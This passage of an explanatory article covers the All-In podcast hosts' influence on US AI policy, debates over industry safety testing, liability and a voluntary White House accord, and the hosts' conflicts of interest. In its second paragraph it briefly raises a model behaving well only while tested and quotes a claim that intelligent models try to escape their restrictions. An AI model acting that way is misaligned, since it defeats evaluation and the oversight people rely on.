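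The plan has several weaknesses. Competitors have a reason to exaggerate a fault if it delays a rival's release. They might also go easy on each other, since each will soon need the others' approval. A host raised the risk that companies would use the tests to steal ideas. Musk answered that the logs would show any attempt to copy a model by distillation. Checking the logs would probably catch large-scale copying, but serious safety testing also takes many queries, and a rival's engineers would still remember what they learned.

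Testing through an API would also come too late for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and a model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. Musk himself said that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions. Nobody would have to act on the results, either. Film ratings have some force because most American cinemas choose to apply them, but an AI company can ignore every warning and sell directly to the public.

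Including Chinese companies would make the tests more useful but harder to arrange. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping were due to meet the following week, and Altman suggested that they could win the Nobel Peace Prize. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts thought a sweeping deal on AI was unlikely.

### Can a company slow down alone?

Sacks thought the companies asking for a slowdown could agree to one themselves. He wrote that they were at the frontier of AI development, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He argued that they already had a reason to be careful because of market pressure and product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Zuckerberg also pointed to the "significant liability" companies face. In CBS News' *It's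 up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said the fears were "becoming a panic".

There is a good case for relying on liability. It doesn't require an official to predict which model will be dangerous, and a company can't use government approval as a defense when something goes wrong. It also avoids the regulatory capture Gurley described in 2023, because the largest companies don't get to help write an approval process that smaller ones can't afford. The European Union has taken a similar approach. Its strict liability rules, under which an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, apply to standalone software from 9 December 2026.

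But liability applies only after the harm, and victims can recover only what the company can pay. It could work well when an agent deletes a customer's files. In the catastrophe that Coxon and Hubinger feared, the company and everyone who could sue it might be gone.

Competition also weakens Sacks's argument. A company that slows down alone makes the whole sacrifice, while its rivals carry on and may build the same dangerous model only a little later. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down and still not want to go first. Zuckerberg's refusal showed that this was a practical problem even among American companies, and Chinese companies had made no promises.

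Sacks recommended an agreement between the companies, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He said the companies were only pretending to need an exemption. He may be right about sharing safety tests, which need not limit what anyone sells. A joint limit on training more capable models would be much closer to the cartel he objected to, and companies probably could not safely agree to one without some legal protection.

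Altman himself, however, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for a waiver, and competition law doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model. These steps can make a company's work safer, even if they do little to slow the industry.

### The White House accord

Trump's call did not settle the government's policy. On 29 September, fifteen days later, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

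Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amodei had wanted outsiders to check the laboratories' work, but these commitments do not require any company to slow down. They are also voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

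## How the summit connects investors, founders and officials

People at the All-In Summit meet mostly away from the stage. The group dinners give them an evening with people they might never have approached. At a shared-interest dinner in 2026, for instance, an investor interested in robots might sit beside people who build them. The poker tournament also keeps strangers at a table together. The parties are bigger and less structured. In 2025 the organisers took over Universal Studios, a film studio and theme park, for a night.

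Group tickets let a company send a whole team to look for customers, investors or recruits. Sponsors can do business at the summit. Google Cloud offered computing credits in 2025, which gave startups a reason to try its service. A startup that builds its product on that service may well keep using it after the credits run out.

In *First, All-In Red-Pilled the Billionaires* (Vanity Fair, 2025), Zoë Bernard called the 2025 summit a "fever-dream capitalist bacchanal". She described guests moving between the Universal Studios parties and VIP lounges amid constant fundraising pitches. Guests told her that the podcast had helped make conservative politics socially acceptable in Silicon Valley and had pushed them towards starting companies.

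BBO Poker Tables published a warmer account of the 2023 summit, though the company has an obvious reason to like a conference that holds a poker tournament. It praised the "thought-provoking banter" and said the audience included architects and retired people as well as founders. La Roche compared the first summit to Berkshire Hathaway's annual meeting, where shareholders gather to hear Warren Buffett.

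These accounts differ more over taste than over facts. Nobody has published a count of the investments or hires that began at a summit, but the pitching Bernard saw suggests that many founders thought pitching there was worth trying. Officials come mostly as speakers. Nobody records the dinners, so it is much harder to tell whom the officials meet.

### From a fundraiser to the White House

Sacks's political donations and fundraising did much to build the hosts' links to the government. In 2022 he gave $1 million to a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election, to support Vance's Senate campaign. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that raised about $12 million, with tickets from $50,000 to $300,000. Two weeks later Trump appeared on the podcast and said, "I love David's house," according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man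 in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

Vance spoke at the summit that September and became vice president in January 2025. The summit contributed little to his rise, since he was already Trump's running mate when he spoke and had worked for Thiel as a technology investor before entering politics.

After the election, Trump's team asked Sacks to join the administration. Sacks said he would if he could keep working at Craft Ventures, and Trump made him White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025. He was a "special government employee", which let him work unpaid for up to 130 days a year while keeping his private job. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Top Tech Goon Uses White House Gig to Promote His Podcast* cites a Semafor report that Sacks was carefully counting separate days to stay as long as possible.

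Sacks gave up that post in March 2026 but still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump appointed the council's first members on 25 March (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). Friedberg is one of them, so half of the podcast's hosts now formally advise the president on science. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen are also members. Basu describes Sacks as a powerful outside adviser who can still reach Trump directly.

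His old informal title, "AI czar", now belongs to Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief. In September 2026, Basu listed Palihapitiya among the possible candidates for a new version of the job, but Trump chose Clayton in October. Clayton will lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

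### "Winning the AI Race", July 2025

The podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum co-hosted a half-day event in Washington, "Winning the AI Race", on 23 July 2025, about six weeks before that year's All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The forum links technology investors and founders with Washington. One of its founders, Jacob Helberg, was then Trump's nominee for a senior post at the State Department.

The hosts and the forum's founders interviewed guests in front of several hundred people at the Andrew Mellon Auditorium. The speakers included Vance, Huang, Lisa Su (chief executive of the chipmaker AMD) and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Vance got a standing ovation. "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders," he said. Friedberg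 told the audience that AI was not destroying jobs and blamed the media for a false story.

Trump then gave a speech of nearly an hour. NYSE's *Winning the AI Race* calls it his first major address on AI since returning to office. He signed three executive orders and afterwards handed Sacks the pen. One order was meant to speed up data centre construction, and another promoted exports of American AI systems. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of accuracy and ideological neutrality.

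The orders carried out parts of the AI Action Plan, a 28-page document with more than 90 recommendations that the White House released the same day. Trump had commissioned it soon after taking office in January. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent six months preparing it, according to Goldman. The plan also recommended loosening federal and state rules, increasing the electricity supply for data centres and limiting China's access to American technology.

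The event was therefore a launch where guests could not have changed the plan, though many of them stood to gain from it. Su, who called the plan "an excellent blueprint", ran a company that would benefit from easier exports and more data centres. The New York Stock Exchange's list of people from the event includes the head of Resemble AI, a startup that The New York Times names among the investments Sacks had kept.

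Sacks originally wanted the podcast to host the event alone. The Times saw a proposal asking sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events "bringing together President Donald Trump and leading A.I. innovators". Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, did not want the administration to seem to endorse the podcast and asked for a co-host, according to two people who spoke to the newspaper. Sacks then approached the Hill and Valley Forum.

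Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the event, but the organisers would not disclose how much the sponsors paid. Sacks's spokeswoman said the podcast lost money on it and that "no V.I.P. reception occurred". In that statement, she did not dispute that the podcast had offered to sell access. SFist (2025) called the plan a "cash grab", relying only on the Times's reporting.

### More events and larger sales

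The Times estimated ticket sales for the 2025 All-In Summit at about $21 million, up from $15 million in 2024. At the list price, that implies about 2,800 attendees, though discounted passes would make the actual income lower.

The hosts have added another gathering, the All-In Liquidity Summit. "Liquidity" means the ability to turn a holding into cash, for example by selling shares in a startup after it goes public. The 2026 edition was in Yountville, in California's Napa Valley. NYSE's *All-In Liquidity Summit* shows that the exchange sponsored it and ran a studio there for interviews about AI, investment trends and where to put money.

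The Liquidity Summit was a natural event for a stock exchange to support, because investors who want to sell often need a company to list its shares. Interviewees included Arora, executives from two large venture capital firms and the head of a satellite company. Dave McCormick, a US senator, talked about AI, energy and defence. The event also brought together investors, company leaders and at least one politician, although McCormick's seven-minute interview with the exchange is little evidence of whom he met. All-In also has a page for meetups, so listeners no longer have to wait for the September summit to meet.

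### Did the summit change AI policy?

The summit has brought officials and investors together. Vance came as a candidate in 2024, Sacks appeared as a White House adviser in 2025, and Trump joined by phone in 2026. But officials and investors also had many other places to meet. A few days before the 2025 summit, the White House held a dinner for technology leaders, and Fortune (2025) counted 33 guests, 13 of them billionaires. Huang did not attend, and Fortune reported that he usually prefers to meet people one to one.

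There is also good evidence that many of these people agree. Basu sums up Sacks's approach as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. Trump has taken much the same line. Three days before Trump's call to Huang, the hosts spent much of an episode presenting the response to Coxon's warning as an organised "doomer" campaign. The word is a dismissive term for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Trump's claim of a "hoax" was similar. However, he had already rejected a slowdown the day before he phoned Huang, and people who already agree with the hosts are more likely to accept an invitation.

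The evidence does not show that a meeting at the summit changed a government decision. The best-documented cases of influence happened elsewhere. In July 2025, Sacks and Huang argued in the Oval Office for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended, according to the Times. The two men had met through Sacks's job in the administration, and Huang's interview at the summit came more than a year later.

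In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model worried the White House enough that it considered a 90-day government review before companies could release such models. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected that the review would take too long and might help China catch up. Sacks had already left his White House post, so Trump's change is evidence that his personal access still mattered. But the summit was months away, and the industry leaders might have succeeded without him.

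Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, three months after that year's summit. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that the White House had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for it for months. The timing alone is poor evidence that the summit led to the order, because so many people with money and access wanted the same thing.

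The hosts' wealth, donations and government posts would give them most of this access even without the summit. Old friendships help too, as Sacks has known Thiel since university and worked with him and Musk at PayPal. Basu reports that Sacks has backed a political operation of more than $100 million to help midterm candidates who support Trump's AI agenda and punish those who want tougher rules. That operation gives members of Congress a much stronger reason to listen to him than an invitation to speak at the summit does.

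Sacks also shared responsibility for AI policy with others. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months of her time as chief of staff, when she coordinated the departments involved.

The podcast is a likelier link between the hosts and officials than the summit. In March 2025, Friedberg and Palihapitiya interviewed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at the White House. Interviews with three more cabinet members followed within about two months. By late 2025 the show had six million downloads a month, which gave the hosts far more chances to make their case than three days in Los Angeles did.

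The summit could still have a slower effect. Repeated meetings build trust, and applause from investors may make a politician more confident in a position. Bernard's guests described something similar, but they were discussing the podcast's effect on Silicon Valley's politics, not on government policy. Politicians may also influence the investors, since they come to win over wealthy donors and a large online audience.

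Events after the 2026 summit are consistent with the summit having a limited role. The audience cheered when Trump dismissed the warnings about AI, but within weeks he signed an accord that led to outside audits and passed over Palihapitiya for the new job.

### The charges against the hosts

Critics have focused on Sacks's investments. The Times counted 708 technology holdings, at least 449 of them in companies that have ties to AI and might benefit from his policies. His filings omit the value of his remaining stakes in AI and cryptocurrency companies and the dates he sold the others. Public Citizen called on him to resign in *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*.

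The White House had given Sacks ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on matters that could affect his own investments. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that let Sacks profit from his position. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, was more worried about Sacks's judgment and asked what he was doing to reduce the risks of AI.

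Sacks replied on the podcast that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had "actually cost me a lot of money". He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. The White House said he had sold or begun selling over 99% of the holdings that could raise a conflict of interest. Benioff, who had spoken at the summit, was among dozens of friends in technology who defended him online.

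Fortune (2025) defended Sacks with more reservations. It argued that he was unlikely to have come to Washington mainly for money, since he was worth an estimated $2 billion, and that the country needed someone who understood AI. It also accepted that Sacks and his friends would naturally gain if he did the job well.

That defence is reasonable as an account of his motives, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Sacks may have lost money overall and still have favoured policies that helped the investments he kept. According to the waivers, those investments were too small to influence his work, but outsiders can't check this without knowing their value.

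The summit also created a smaller conflict of interest for Sacks. His spokeswoman said he had given up podcast income related to AI and cryptocurrency, such as sponsorship, but could still share in ticket sales. In 2025 he could therefore earn money from a conference whose guests had a stake in the policies he was working on. His presence may have helped sell tickets, though the summit had drawn large crowds before he took office.

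The charge of partisanship is harder to settle. Bernard traced the hosts' move from criticising Trump to supporting him. In an interview on Spokane Public Radio (2026), a critic said Sacks had first backed Florida governor Ron DeSantis for president, then taken up trade and mass immigration to align himself with Trump's movement. Sacks said he was a populist on the side of working people. He objected on free speech grounds to social media companies' bans on Trump and others.

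The hosts do not all agree about Trump. Calacanis often criticises him over Iran and inflation, though he shares the others' belief that AI is revolutionary. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to "a variety of opinions" and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead. Some people inside AI laboratories fear that this openness will instead lead voters and politicians to treat any warning about catastrophic risk as an attack on Trump.
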